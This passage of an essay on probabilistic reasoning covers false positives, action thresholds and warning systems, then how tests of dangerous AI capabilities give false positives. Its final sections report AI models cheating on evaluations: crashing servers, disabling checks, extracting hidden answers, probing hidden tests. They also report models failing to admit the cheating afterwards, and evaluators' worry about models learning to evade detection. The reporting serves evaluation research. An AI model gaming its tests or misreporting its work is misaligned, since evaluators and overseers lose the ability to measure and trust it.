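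Rottman also considers whether physicians allowed for one kind of misfire, a result that belonged to another patient, when they judged the posterior but not when they stated the test's error rates. If so, they would look less rational than they were. But this allowance would make their judgments after positive results lower than Bayes' rule implies, and about 64% were higher. It could explain part of the error after negative results, where about two-thirds of judgments were too high, because a possible mix-up is a reason not to be fully reassured.

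### Weak and strong evidence

Rottman's equation implies that the average physician treats tests with a likelihood ratio below about 20 as stronger than they are, because the added amount outweighs the low value of b₁. It also implies that physicians give too little weight to a positive result from a stronger test. The estimates are too imprecise to show exactly where the change occurs.

The economists Ned Augenblick, Eben Lazarus and Michael Thaler found that people infer too much from weak signals and too little from strong ones in laboratory experiments, sports betting and financial markets. They argue that people know which way to revise a belief but not how far, and so revise it by a middling amount. Suppose someone treats every positive as the geometric mean of its true likelihood ratio and a default of 3. A positive with a ratio of 1.2 then counts as 1.9, and one with a ratio of 100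 counts as only 17.

In the 1960s, before base-rate neglect became famous, studies mainly found that people inferred too little from strong evidence. In Ward Edwards's best-known problem, one bag holds 70% red chips and another holds 30%. Someone draws twelve chips at random from one of the bags, replacing each chip after drawing it. If eight are red and four are blue, the chance that the bag is the mostly red one is 97%, but people typically said 70 to 80%. Neglecting the prior can't explain this error, because the two bags were equally likely to begin with.

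Mandel describes a later experiment with James Williams in which participants saw 20 patients one at a time and then judged the probability of an illness. Across 28 such problems, they overestimated low probabilities and underestimated high ones. *What should we expect in comparing human causal inference to Bayesian models?* (2021) reports that people who judged causes from charts also responded too weakly to differences in the strength of the evidence, whichever chart design they used.

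A decision-maker who receives several positive results of different quality will probably see a finding with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and one with a ratio of 100 as more alike than they are. Stating each result's ratio, or at least how often a harmless case would produce the same result, gives readers a better basis for judging it than their sense of a typical positive.

### What the errors show

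Konuk's experiment is the hardest to explain without some neglect of the prior. The story came with a diagram in which participants could count the youths and elders among the leaders, yet they still gave too much weight to the second selection. Rottman's physicians underweighted their priors rather than neglecting them, giving them about two-thirds of the proper weight. Mandel adds that people never supply a prior in the standard problems. These problems test whether people can combine statistics, and someone who fails may still revise her own beliefs sensibly.

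The problems themselves are partly at fault. The Harvard question did not state the test's sensitivity, and many people take a "false-positive rate of 5%" to mean that 5% of positives are false. The answers of 94% in Krynski's study show how common this misreading is, and the version with the cyst nearly eliminated them. Even with clearer problems and better formats, most people still answer incorrectly. About 60% of participants in Krynski's first experiment got the cyst version wrong, and on average about three-quarters of people get problems stated in natural frequencies wrong.

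People may reasonably doubt the numbers they are given. Physicians rarely test patients about whom they know nothing, so they might assume a higher prior than the one stated. In the Harvard problem, though, an answer of 95% requires a prior of about 49%. That correction is hard to defend as reasonable, because the question gave a prior of 0.1% and told them to assume no knowledge of symptoms.

Doubt about the testing procedure can't justify over-inference from weak evidence, because possible misfires make a positive result weaker evidence. Such doubt is a better defence of under-inference from strong evidence. Suppose an experimenter says that a positive has a likelihood ratio of 1,000, but a participant suspects a 1% misfire probability and treats the ratio as roughly 100. The experimenter will record an error, though the participant may have reasoned correctly.

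None of these experiments directly tests how people allow for misfires. In the Harvard and mammography problems, the stated false-positive rate covers every kind of error. A benign cyst is a harmless case that sets off a working test, as the moon set off the radar in Greenland. Rottman mentions misreported results but did not ask physicians how common they thought these were. Dewitt and colleagues left a source's accuracy uncertain, but they mainly studied how people's trust in the source should change. Naming a misfire, such as a contaminated swab, might reduce overestimates in the same way as mentioning a cyst, since it also gives a cause for the false positives.

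## When a positive result is strong enough to act on

Someone who has worked out that a danger is 9% probable still has to decide what to do about it, and that depends on what a mistake would cost. Let C be the cost of acting when the danger is absent. Let L be the net loss that acting in time avoids when the danger is present, after subtracting the cost of the action. If the posterior is p, the average gain from acting instead of doing nothing is:

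pL − (1 − p)C

The gain is positive when p is above the action threshold:

action threshold = C / (C + L)

In odds form, the rule is to act when the posterior odds of danger exceed C / L.

If C = 1 and L = 50, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. At this threshold, an average of one in 51 alarms is real. Acting on the 50 false alarms loses 50 in total, and acting on the real one saves 50. It can therefore be right to act on a positive result that is very probably false.

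The same formula is standard in medicine. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the treatment threshold as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who doesn't. Substituting L for B and C for H gives C / (C + L). An example in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* assigns a harm of 95 to a missed disease, 15 to a treated one, 5 to an unneeded intervention and 0 to leaving a healthy person alone. C is then 5 and L is 95 − 15 = 80, so the threshold is 5.9%. With those values, the 7.8% posterior in the mammography problem would be enough to intervene.

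Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the formula counts harm twice if physicians define a disease by the events they hope to prevent. A similar mistake is easy to make with safety tests. Suppose a test detects cracks in dams, one cracked dam in ten collapses, and a collapse does 500 units of harm. Ignoring a crack then does 50 units of harm on average. An engineer who uses 50 for L should compare the threshold with the probability of a crack. If she compares it with the probability of a collapse, she allows twice for the cracked dams that hold.

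### Cheap and costly responses

One result can justify a mild response without justifying a drastic one. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two extreme examples. Malaria can kill quickly, so clinicians may treat it even when it is not very probable. But they want to be nearly certain before starting chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion.

The table compares two invented responses to the same danger. The costly one prevents more of the harm.

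| | Cheap precaution | Costly action |
|---|---|---|
| Cost if the danger is absent (C) | 1 | 20 |
| Net loss avoided if it is present (L) | 50 | 80 |
| Action threshold | 2% | 20% |
| Likelihood ratio needed, from a prior of 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 250 |

The last row gives the likelihood ratio at which the posterior odds reach C / L. The earlier test that misfired in 1% of runs had a likelihood ratio of about 100, so a positive result would justify the minor precaution but not the major action.

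When both responses are available, they need to be compared with each other as well as with doing nothing. Choosing the costly action over the precaution adds 19 to the loss from a false alarm and 30 to the benefit of a true one, so the costly action is the better choice only at a posterior above 19 / (19 + 30), or 39%. At a posterior of 30%, the costly action is better than doing nothing, but the precaution is better still.

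A reversible response usually has a lower C, because people can end it once they learn that the alarm was false. The bomber crews who started their engines in June 1980 could switch them off again, whereas nobody can recall a launched missile. Some AI companies' precautionary rules also amount to a low threshold, because they add safeguards when a developer can't rule out a dangerous ability.

### When a second test is worth the delay

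Often a third choice is to test again before deciding. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the lower one, the physician should withhold treatment, and above the upper one she should treat at once. The test is worth doing only between the two, where the benefit of possibly changing her decision outweighs the test's drawbacks.

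Suppose a first positive result has raised the probability of danger to 30%, and the costly action from the table is the only one available. A second test costs 1, detects the danger 90% of the time and has an overall false-positive rate of 5%, with errors independent of the first test's. Waiting for its result delays the action, and acting late avoids a loss of only 60 instead of 80.

| Choice | Average result if the danger is present | Average result if it is absent | Overall average, less the cost of testing |
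|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Act now | +80 | −20 | 10.0 |
| Wait, and act if an independent test is positive | +54 | −1 | 14.5 |
| Wait, and act if a rerun with a probable shared fault is positive | +54 | −17.3 | 3.1 |

The independent test is worth the delay in this case. It will miss one real danger in ten, and the delay will reduce the benefit of catching the others, but the test prevents nearly all the needless action. Waiting is worthwhile unless it removes about 46% or more of the benefit of acting. With the delay as given, the two thresholds are 3.6% and 40%. Above 40%, the loss from waiting outweighs the benefit of catching false alarms.

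In the last row, the second test may share the first one's fault. If the danger is absent, there is an assumed six in seven chance that a lasting fault caused the first positive and will cause another. The rerun would then correct few false positives, so acting at once would be better than waiting for it.

A second test is also useless if neither result would change the decision. A negative result from the independent test would lower the probability of danger from 30% to 4.3%. That probability is too low to justify the major action but still above the 2% threshold for the minor precaution, so someone considering only the precaution should take it without waiting. If both responses are available, it often makes sense to take the precaution while the second test is running.

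### When nobody knows the probabilities

A decision needs only enough information to tell which side of the threshold the posterior is on. The comparison can therefore be useful even when the prior and the misfire probability m are so uncertain that any single figure for the posterior would be falsely precise.

Break-even analysis starts from the threshold and works out how large an unknown quantity would have to be to change the decision. Take a test that never misses, has a negligible working false-positive rate, and always comes out positive when it misfires. Its likelihood ratio is 1/m, so acting is right as long as:

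m < prior odds × (L / C)

With a prior of 1 in 1,000, the minor precaution is worth taking if the misfire rate m is below about 5%, and the more disruptive action only if m is below about 0.4%. People who disagree about whether m is 0.5% or 3% can therefore agree to take the precaution but not the more disruptive action, without settling the value of m.

If the prior is uncertain too, an evaluator can calculate the posterior at the ends of both ranges. Here the prior is somewhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100:

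| | m = 0.5% | m = 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Prior of 1 in 1,000 | 17% | 3.2% |
| Prior of 1 in 100 | 67% | 25% |

All four posteriors are above 2%, so the precaution is justified whichever one is correct. The costly action has a threshold of 20%, so it is wrong at the lower prior and right at the higher one, for both values of m. An evaluator with time for one more inquiry would usually do better to study how common the danger is than to audit the test.

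If no further inquiry is possible, the ranges alone aren't enough to settle whether to act, because they don't show how much weight to give each prior. Suppose m is 1%. Someone who considers the two priors equally likely should use their average, 0.55%, which gives a posterior of 36%, high enough to act on. Someone who gives the higher prior only a 10% chance should use 0.19%, which gives a posterior of 16%, too low to act on.

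Some people would rather guard against the worst mistake. In this example, acting when the true figure is 3.2% would lose 17 on average, while doing nothing when it is 67% would lose 47, so they would act. But the choice under this rule doesn't depend on how believable the extremes are, and anyone can change it by widening the range. Declining to choose has the same consequences as deciding to do nothing.

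Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes a different way to describe such uncertainty, based on a mathematical theory of evidence. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a proposition, Plausibility is what remains after subtracting the evidence against it, and the gap between them measures ignorance. Lohn's example is a die with one starred side, two blank sides and three hidden sides. The Belief that it will land on a star is one in six (17%), because only one side is known to have one. The Plausibility is four in six (67%), because only two sides are known not to. Assuming that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones would give a probability of one in three.

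These figures can help show where people disagree. In one study, a group worried about AI put the probability that it would cause an existential catastrophe at 25%, and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%. Lohn shows that both groups could have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%. They would then disagree about the evidence against catastrophe, with the sceptics about 50% certain that none will occur and the worried group only 0.15% certain. Nobody asked the groups the questions that would show whether this is so. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is on each side.

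The method is less useful for deciding whether to act on a positive test. In another of Lohn's examples, an accusation from a witness who is 80% reliable justifies an 80% Belief in guilt. By the same reasoning, a positive from an otherwise perfect test that misfires 1% of the time would justify a 99% Belief in danger, which is the false positive fallacy again. The analyst has to add the prior as a separate piece of evidence, and the answer then depends on how she combines the two. Dempster's rule discards the conflict between the sources and rescales what is left. With a prior of 1 in 1,000, it gives 9.1%, the same as Bayes' rule. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance and gives a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99%. Almost any action threshold lies between those two figures. Lohn acknowledges that the variety of answers is an important shortcoming.

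The costs may be as uncertain as the probabilities. Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026), in *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, note that New Zealand values a life at 2.7 million US dollars in such calculations and the United States at 12.5 million. They tested eruption forecasts against past records from five volcanoes, varying both the cost of a false alarm and the loss from a missed eruption over several orders of magnitude. For each alarm setting, they plotted the combinations of cost and loss at which the forecasts would break even.

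At Whakaari in New Zealand, the most valuable threshold for acting turned out to be 0.85 to 0.90 on the forecasting model's scale, which runs from 0 to 1 but is not a calibrated probability. Because nobody could have known this in advance, Ardid and colleagues recommend starting at about 0.65 to 0.70, where the forecasts remain worthwhile over a wide range of costs. At Ontake in Japan, where an eruption killed 63 people in 2014, they estimate that acting on forecasts would have avoided about 90% of the losses despite 40 false alarms. The forecasts caught the eruption, so the 40 closures together must have cost only about a tenth as much as the eruption did. But the test covered only one eruption and assumed that everyone would have obeyed the closures.

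### What people pay for warnings

The threshold formula also determines how much a warning system is worth and which of its errors do the most harm. *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* (Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee, 2026) tested whether people's choices reflect this. The 207 participants, mostly students at the University of Arkansas, each started with $25. A participant who drew a black ball lost $20 unless he had paid $5 for protection. Here C is 5 and L is 15, so a person who cares only about average earnings should buy protection when the chance of a black ball is above 25%.

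Participants could bid up to $5 for a hint about the ball. The hint came from a gremlin picked at random from a group. Some gremlins were honest, some always said "black" and some always said "white", so the make-up of the group determined the rates of false positives and misses. Participants knew the make-up and the prior, which was 10%, 20%, 30% or 50%.

The benchmark value of a hint is the average cost without it minus the average cost of following it. If the chance of a black ball is 10%, the cheapest policy without a hint is never to buy protection, which costs $2 on average. With a perfect hint, the participant buys protection only one time in ten, which costs $0.50 on average, so the hint is worth $1.50. The table shows the value of a perfect hint at two priors and how much each kind of error reduces it.

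| Chance of a black ball | Value of a perfect hint | Reduction from a 20% false-positive rate | Reduction from a 20% miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.50 | $0.90 | $0.30 |
| 50% | $2.50 | $0.50 | $1.50 |

Bids should therefore fall mainly with the false-positive rate for rare dangers and mainly with the miss rate for common ones.

Average bids were close to the benchmark, but they did not follow this pattern. At every prior, participants reduced their bids about as much for false positives as for misses. At the two lower priors, they overpaid by $0.61 on average for hints whose only errors were false positives. At the two higher priors, they reduced their bids too little as misses became more frequent.

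Participants' attitudes to risk can't fully explain this. Participants had also chosen whether to buy protection when they knew the probabilities and had no hint, and the pattern remained after Ugarov and colleagues allowed for those choices. In theory, risk aversion makes people mind misses more, relative to false positives, at any prior. It might explain why participants tolerated false positives when the danger was rare, but not why they tolerated misses when it was common.

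Poor updating is not a full explanation either. Participants had estimated the probability of a black ball after each possible hint, and they made the kinds of errors found in other experiments on Bayes' rule. But those with more accurate estimates did not adjust their bids any better.

Ugarov and colleagues conclude that many participants counted dishonest gremlins without distinguishing between the two errors. When asked how they used the hints, 70 of 206 mentioned the presence or share of dishonest gremlins. Their protection choices support this conclusion. If the only dishonest gremlins in a group always say "black", a hint of "white" must be true. Yet 28% of participants bought protection after such a hint, compared with 5% when every gremlin was honest.

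The stakes were small, and a 10% chance of danger is high by the standards of safety testing. If people make the same mistake with rarer dangers, the consequences will be worse. When the prior probability of danger is 1 in 1,000, a test with a 5% false-positive rate gives about 50 false alarms for each real danger, while a 5% miss rate overlooks one real danger in 20. Someone who treats the two error rates as equivalent will approve a system that produces far more alarms than they expect. Ugarov and colleagues suggest that buyers may eventually ignore such a system, as they might a smoke alarm that keeps going off needlessly.

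### Whether false alarms make people ignore warnings

This loss of response is called the cry-wolf effect. If it is real, each false alarm does harm beyond its immediate effects, and C should include that harm. *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness* models flood warnings with this effect, so that public trust depends on the warning system's recent successes and failures. In the model, more false alarms lead to less preparation and more damage, so the best warning threshold must account for lost trust.

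About 75% of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, and the evidence on whether false alarms make warnings less effective is mixed. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* found that tornadoes killed between 12% and 29% more people and injured between 14% and 32% more in parts of the country where the false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the Southeast and found that a county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether residents took protective action. Residents' estimates of the ratio were unrelated to the true figure, and those who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter.

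Casualties are a better measure than survey answers, but areas with many false alarms may also differ in housing or in the tornadoes they get. The survey result makes it less likely that people keep count of false alarms and lower their trust accordingly, though they might still respond to a few memorable ones. Residents of the town of Carnation stopped evacuating after repeated false alarms, as Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* recounts.

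Evidence from other settings is also mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* found that drivers complied less when a warning system gave many false alarms, but it cites simulator studies in which compliance hardly changed. Ardid and colleagues point out that tsunami warning systems have high false-alarm rates and still get people to evacuate.

Suppose each false alarm reduces the value of future warnings by d. The break-even threshold for the minor precaution then rises from 1/51 to (1 + d) / (51 + d). If the lost trust does twice as much harm as the false alarm itself (d = 2), the threshold is still only 5.7%. To raise it to 20%, the lost trust would have to do more than 11 times as much harm. A modest cry-wolf effect is therefore a reason to be somewhat more selective, but it doesn't justify waiting until a danger is probable.

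Including a probability in a warning may reduce the harm false alarms do to trust and compliance. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports research by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn in which people trusted and followed weather warnings more when the warnings included a probability. If a warning gives a 30% chance of a tornado and none appears, that does not show that the forecast was wrong.

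### Why people hesitate to warn

People can also lose trust in the individual who gave the warning. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants and finds that people are reluctant to warn of unlikely but very large risks because they expect blame if nothing happens. In one study, participants imagined being experts who saw a 5% chance of a virus that would kill millions. They could recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine, which would be wasted if the virus never emerged. On a scale from 1 to 7, their willingness to warn averaged 4.56 if the public would know their names and 5.25 if they could stay anonymous.

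The reluctance is specific to improbable risks. Participants in another study feared more blame for warning of a 1% chance that a storm would kill 100 million people than of a 99% chance that one would kill a million, although the expected number of deaths is about the same. When Caviola and colleagues asked 500 AI researchers about risks from AI, they too worried more about criticism for warning of an unlikely major risk than of a likely smaller one. All these situations were hypothetical, and the differences were moderate. But the fear has some basis, because people, including judges and lawyers, rated a warning as less justified if the risk did not materialise.

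The person who gives a warning takes the blame if it is a false alarm, while most of the benefit of a correct warning goes to others. Her threshold for warning is therefore higher than would be best for everyone. Caviola and colleagues propose systems that let experts warn anonymously. They also found that people blamed a warner less for a false alarm if she had said how likely the risk was.

The threshold can also differ between the person who warns and the people who have to respond. The blog post *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* argues that if losing the flock is a hundred times worse than a false alarm, a shepherd should accept up to 99 false alarms to prevent one loss. A commenter replied that the ratio might be 100 for the shepherd but only 10 for his neighbours, who have to come running. The neighbours would then stop responding at a much lower rate of false alarms than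 the shepherd should accept.

The post recommends judging people who give warnings by their whole record of predictions instead of by single failures. For rare dangers, that record has to be long. If someone gives fifty independent warnings and correctly estimates a 2% chance of each danger, there is still a 36% chance that none of the dangers will occur. With about 150 such warnings, that chance falls to 5%.

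## How tests of dangerous AI capabilities give false positives

One argument is that positive results from dangerous-capability evaluations need no discounting, because a model that has done something can do it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) makes this argument most clearly, stating that completing a task "conclusively establishes the presence of those capabilities" and so sets a lower bound on what the model can do. A failure proves much less, because better prompts or tools might have brought out the ability. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, likewise find that current evaluations readily produce evidence that a model can do something but rarely produce rigorous evidence that it can't.

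The argument is strongest for tests like *ExploitGym*, a benchmark of 898 tasks based on real software vulnerabilities. For each task, the test environment generates a new secret string that an AI agent can obtain only by running unauthorised code on the target system. The agent can't have memorised the string, because it didn't exist during training, and has no realistic chance of guessing it. The grader only has to compare two strings. A success therefore has a very large likelihood ratio for the claim that the agent can break into that system, and even a sceptic with a very low prior should accept the claim.

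Safety decisions usually depend on more than whether the model passed the test. The evaluator also has to know that the model succeeded by using the skill she wanted to measure, and that this skill is enough to cause the harm she is worried about. *ExploitGym* uses a second AI agent to check whether a successful attack relied on the intended vulnerability or on an easier one. *Ten thousand cyber labs for training and eval* argues that some cyber benchmarks reliably show whether a model reached the goal but give much weaker evidence of how it got there.

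Documented cases from 2025 and 2026 show five ways these steps fail. Each affects one or more terms of the misfire formula, where m is the probability that the procedure goes wrong, k is the probability that it then gives a positive, and f is the false-positive rate of a test that works as designed.

### Contamination

In February 2026 OpenAI explained why it had stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix real bugs in open-source software. For some tasks, every leading model it tested could reproduce either the original human-written fix or the exact wording of details in the problem statement. The models had evidently seen those tasks in training. OpenAI also found signs that having seen them helped the models succeed, because some tests check for details that the problem statement omits.

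Some tests of hacking ability have the same weakness as SWE-bench Verified, which does not itself test a dangerous capability. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* points out that some cyber benchmarks use vulnerabilities whose causes, patches or methods of attack are already public. Exploiting one may still take real offensive work, but success does not show that the model could have discovered the vulnerability before it was published.

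Contamination raises m, while k depends on how close the model is to the pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is 60% and a model has memorised the answers to a fifth of the tasks. If it can solve half of the rest, it scores 20% + 40% = 60% and passes, although its real ability is 50%. If it can solve only a fifth of the rest, it scores 36% and still fails. Contamination of this size therefore causes false positives mainly among models just below the pass mark, where the decision is already hardest.

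Asking a model to recite the answers, as OpenAI did, shows that it has seen the tasks but not how much this raised its score. An evaluator can estimate the increase by giving the model new tasks of similar difficulty.

### Cheating during the test

A model can also find a shortcut during the test. Hamin and Edelman (2025), of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US standards agency NIST, define evaluation cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluators implemented it. By this definition, a model can cheat without breaking an explicit rule or understanding that it has done anything wrong, because the score still doesn't measure the intended skill.

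CAISI built an AI tool to search transcripts of its past evaluations for cheating, and its staff checked each successful case the tool found. The rates are lower bounds because the tool may have missed some cases.

| Benchmark | Intended task | How some models cheated | Runs solved by cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solve puzzles from hacking competitions | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
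| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real software bugs | Looked up a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real software bugs | Disabled checks or wrote code to suit the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version) | Exploit a known vulnerability in a server | Crashed the server by overloading it | 4.8% |

If a model without the relevant skill passed by cheating in 4.8% of runs, the likelihood ratio of a single pass could not exceed about 21. At 0.3%, the limit would be about 330. But CAISI's rates are averages, and its account shows that cheating varied by model and task. On Cybench, only o3 and GPT-5, two of the more capable models, cheated successfully. On CVE-Bench, several models, including the much older GPT-4o, found loopholes in the same few tasks. A pass on one of those tasks is much weaker evidence of skill than the average rate suggests, and a second model's pass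 adds little evidence because both models may have used the same loophole.

Most attempts to cheat failed. Every model tried to guess the secret string on at least one Cybench task, and some did so in most of their runs, but no guess was correct. For guessing, k is zero, so it causes no false positives however often models try it.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found attempted cheating in every model it examined. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the number of models as five and GPT-5.4's rate as 14.1%. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) reports that asking the models whether they had cheated was not a reliable way to detect it. They did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it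 either. AISI therefore reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result, and believes no undetected cheating has inflated its published figures. CAISI warns that spot checks can miss rare cheating and recommends using AI tools to search more of the transcripts.

Another check is to give models tasks that nobody can solve honestly. CAISI describes an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made impossible versions of common benchmarks. Some leading models cheated in most cases. Any pass on such a task is a false positive, so the pass rate directly estimates mk, which is otherwise hard to measure. The estimate is imperfect because models may cheat more when they can't solve a task honestly, but a model without the skill is in much the same position on an ordinary task.

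It is unclear whether cheating will become more common as models improve. In the experiment with impossible tasks, more capable models generally cheated more. AISI found no clear trend and attributes the differences largely to how developers train their models. If better models succeeded at cheating more often, k would rise and tests would produce more false positives, even if the rate of attempts stayed the same.

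### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating can affect a result so much that evaluators cannot settle on a number. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol using its standard set of software tasks (METR, 2026). According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. The evaluation measures the model's 50% time horizon, which eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate.

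METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests that would grade its work. The estimated time horizon depended on what METR did with such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
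|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Counting cheating as success gives a figure far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. It also credits Sol with work it did not do, such as solving a problem whose answer it had extracted. Counting cheating as failure may understate Sol's ability, because Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had not found a shortcut. But 11.3 hours is not a safe lower limit, because any cheating that METR failed to detect still counts as success. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, so the interval runs from 13 hours to more than a year.

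METR believes that the prompts in its agent software and the exact wording of the tasks can also affect the cheating rate, so another evaluator could get a different m with the same model and tasks.

METR judged the danger from other evidence. Scores on other benchmarks, which OpenAI shared with it, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. METR therefore did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research, or that it met the Critical threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. Sol may have cheated on the other benchmarks too, but cheating would probably have raised its scores, so it gives little reason to suspect that Sol had an exceptional ability that the scores didn't reflect. The argument depends on what OpenAI chose to share. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the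 post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

METR was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would be more worried if a future model showed much less misbehaviour, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. An evaluator who sees few signs of cheating therefore needs to know how likely her methods were to catch it before she concludes that m is low.

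### Errors by graders

Many evaluations use an AI model to grade answers. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on chemical and biological questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the main grader. To check the grader, three experts scored 50 of the answers for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 100, without seeing which model had written them or the AI grader's scores. The experts' averages were 46, 44 and 36, while the AI grader's was 60. If a developer had set a threshold of 50, the AI grader's average would have crossed it, but none of the experts' averages would have.

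The gap was largest for the answers that the experts considered least harmful. A lenient pass mark like this raises f because the grader, though working as designed, rates mild answers as dangerous. Jin and colleagues found that the AI grader ranked answers in roughly the same order as the experts, so they use its scores to compare models and not to measure absolute risk. When the grader scored how well models resisted manipulation, it rated them about 24 points safer than the experts did, so the same grader can produce false negatives on another part of an evaluation.

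A grader that is a computer program can also fail. CVE-Bench's program checked whether the target server had stopped responding, so it could not distinguish a skilful attack from a crude one. The benchmark's developers have since closed several such loopholes, and *CVE-Bench v2.0* sets the standard that an agent should get a "success" if and only if it has completed the task. Such a loophole raises m, and k may be close to 1 for any model that finds it.

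Human graders can also produce false positives. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which novices attempted laboratory work with or without AI. One step was to pick the right pieces of DNA from a collection, which a participant could do entirely on a computer. In the AI group, 60 people requested materials, and the study counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly.

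Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' laboratory notebooks. Many people had requested several pieces, only some of which were correct, and then used the wrong ones. By the last attempt, only 33 had used the right pieces. The original grading had passed all 33, but also 23 of the 27 who got the step wrong. A pass had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2, so it was very weak evidence that a person had chosen correctly.

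This error also hid a reason why participants failed. Only 12 people in the AI group completed the DNA task. If 56 had started with the right pieces, most of them would seem to have failed for lack of practical skill. Rodriguez and colleagues excluded people who had used the wrong pieces or the wrong method, which left 29 who could have succeeded, so the success rate for the practical part was 41%, not 21%. The AI models had often given bad advice, and the 2026 models they tested no longer make several of the same mistakes. Correcting a false positive about the older models therefore gives more reason to worry about newer ones.

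### Help built into the set-up

A test may give away part of the answer. CAISI discovered that its staff had accidentally left the solution to a Cybench task in a configuration file, where AI agents found it. An accident like this raises m, and k is close to 1 for any model that looks through the available files. An unexpected pass by a weak model is one warning sign. An evaluator can confirm the problem by removing the suspected hint and running the task again.

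Evaluators sometimes deliberately supply help and underestimate its effect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet. The AI users did much better on almost every benchmark. The exception was a long virology exercise, where they averaged 0.534 and the others averaged 0.582, a difference that was not statistically significant. The study attributes this result to both groups having been given the key scientific paper, so the task involved reading rather than searching for information.

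The comparison group exposed the problem and so prevented a false positive. Without it, a score of 53% from novices using AI might have looked like evidence that the AI had enabled them to do advanced virology. Everyone received the paper by design, so its effect would be part of f. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Testing people alone shows how much they can do with ordinary resources, and testing the AI alone shows whether the people working with it contributed anything.

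### Tests that are easier than the harm

Even a model that passes a test without cheating or help, and is graded correctly, may be unable to cause the harm in question. The basic reason, according to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), is that evaluators can't let an amateur try to build a biological weapon with AI, but they can test whether a model helps someone pass a multiple-choice exam on how to make a pathogen. A model that knows enough to help with the exam but not enough to help build the weapon will give a false positive.

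This is the same kind of error as the Greenland radar's response to the moon, so it raises f but not m. Evaluators can detect it only by comparing the test with a more realistic one.

Cybersecurity evaluators can reduce false positives by adding harder stages to their tests. Anthropic notes that many tests require a model to trigger a software bug, which shows that the bug is reachable but not that an attacker could do any harm with it. A newer benchmark, ExploitBench, tests 16 capabilities involved in turning a bug into a usable attack. They are arranged in five tiers, and a program verifies each one. Evaluators can then see how far a model got instead of treating success at the first stage as proof that it could complete the last.

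Some practitioners think current tests are far from measuring real danger. David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, 2026) that the tests cover only the most basic skills, and that his company's AI agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. If he is right, a model with a top score may be unable to carry out a real attack, or it may be able to do much more than the test can measure.

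### Biology scores and trials with novices

The gap between test results and actual harm is best documented in biology, where researchers have run both kinds of study. Models outscore experts on written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026) reports that leading experts averaged 22% on the parts they took, while the latest models scored 55 to 61%. A researcher who worked on Hong's trial adds, in a post published by METR (2026), that OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialities.

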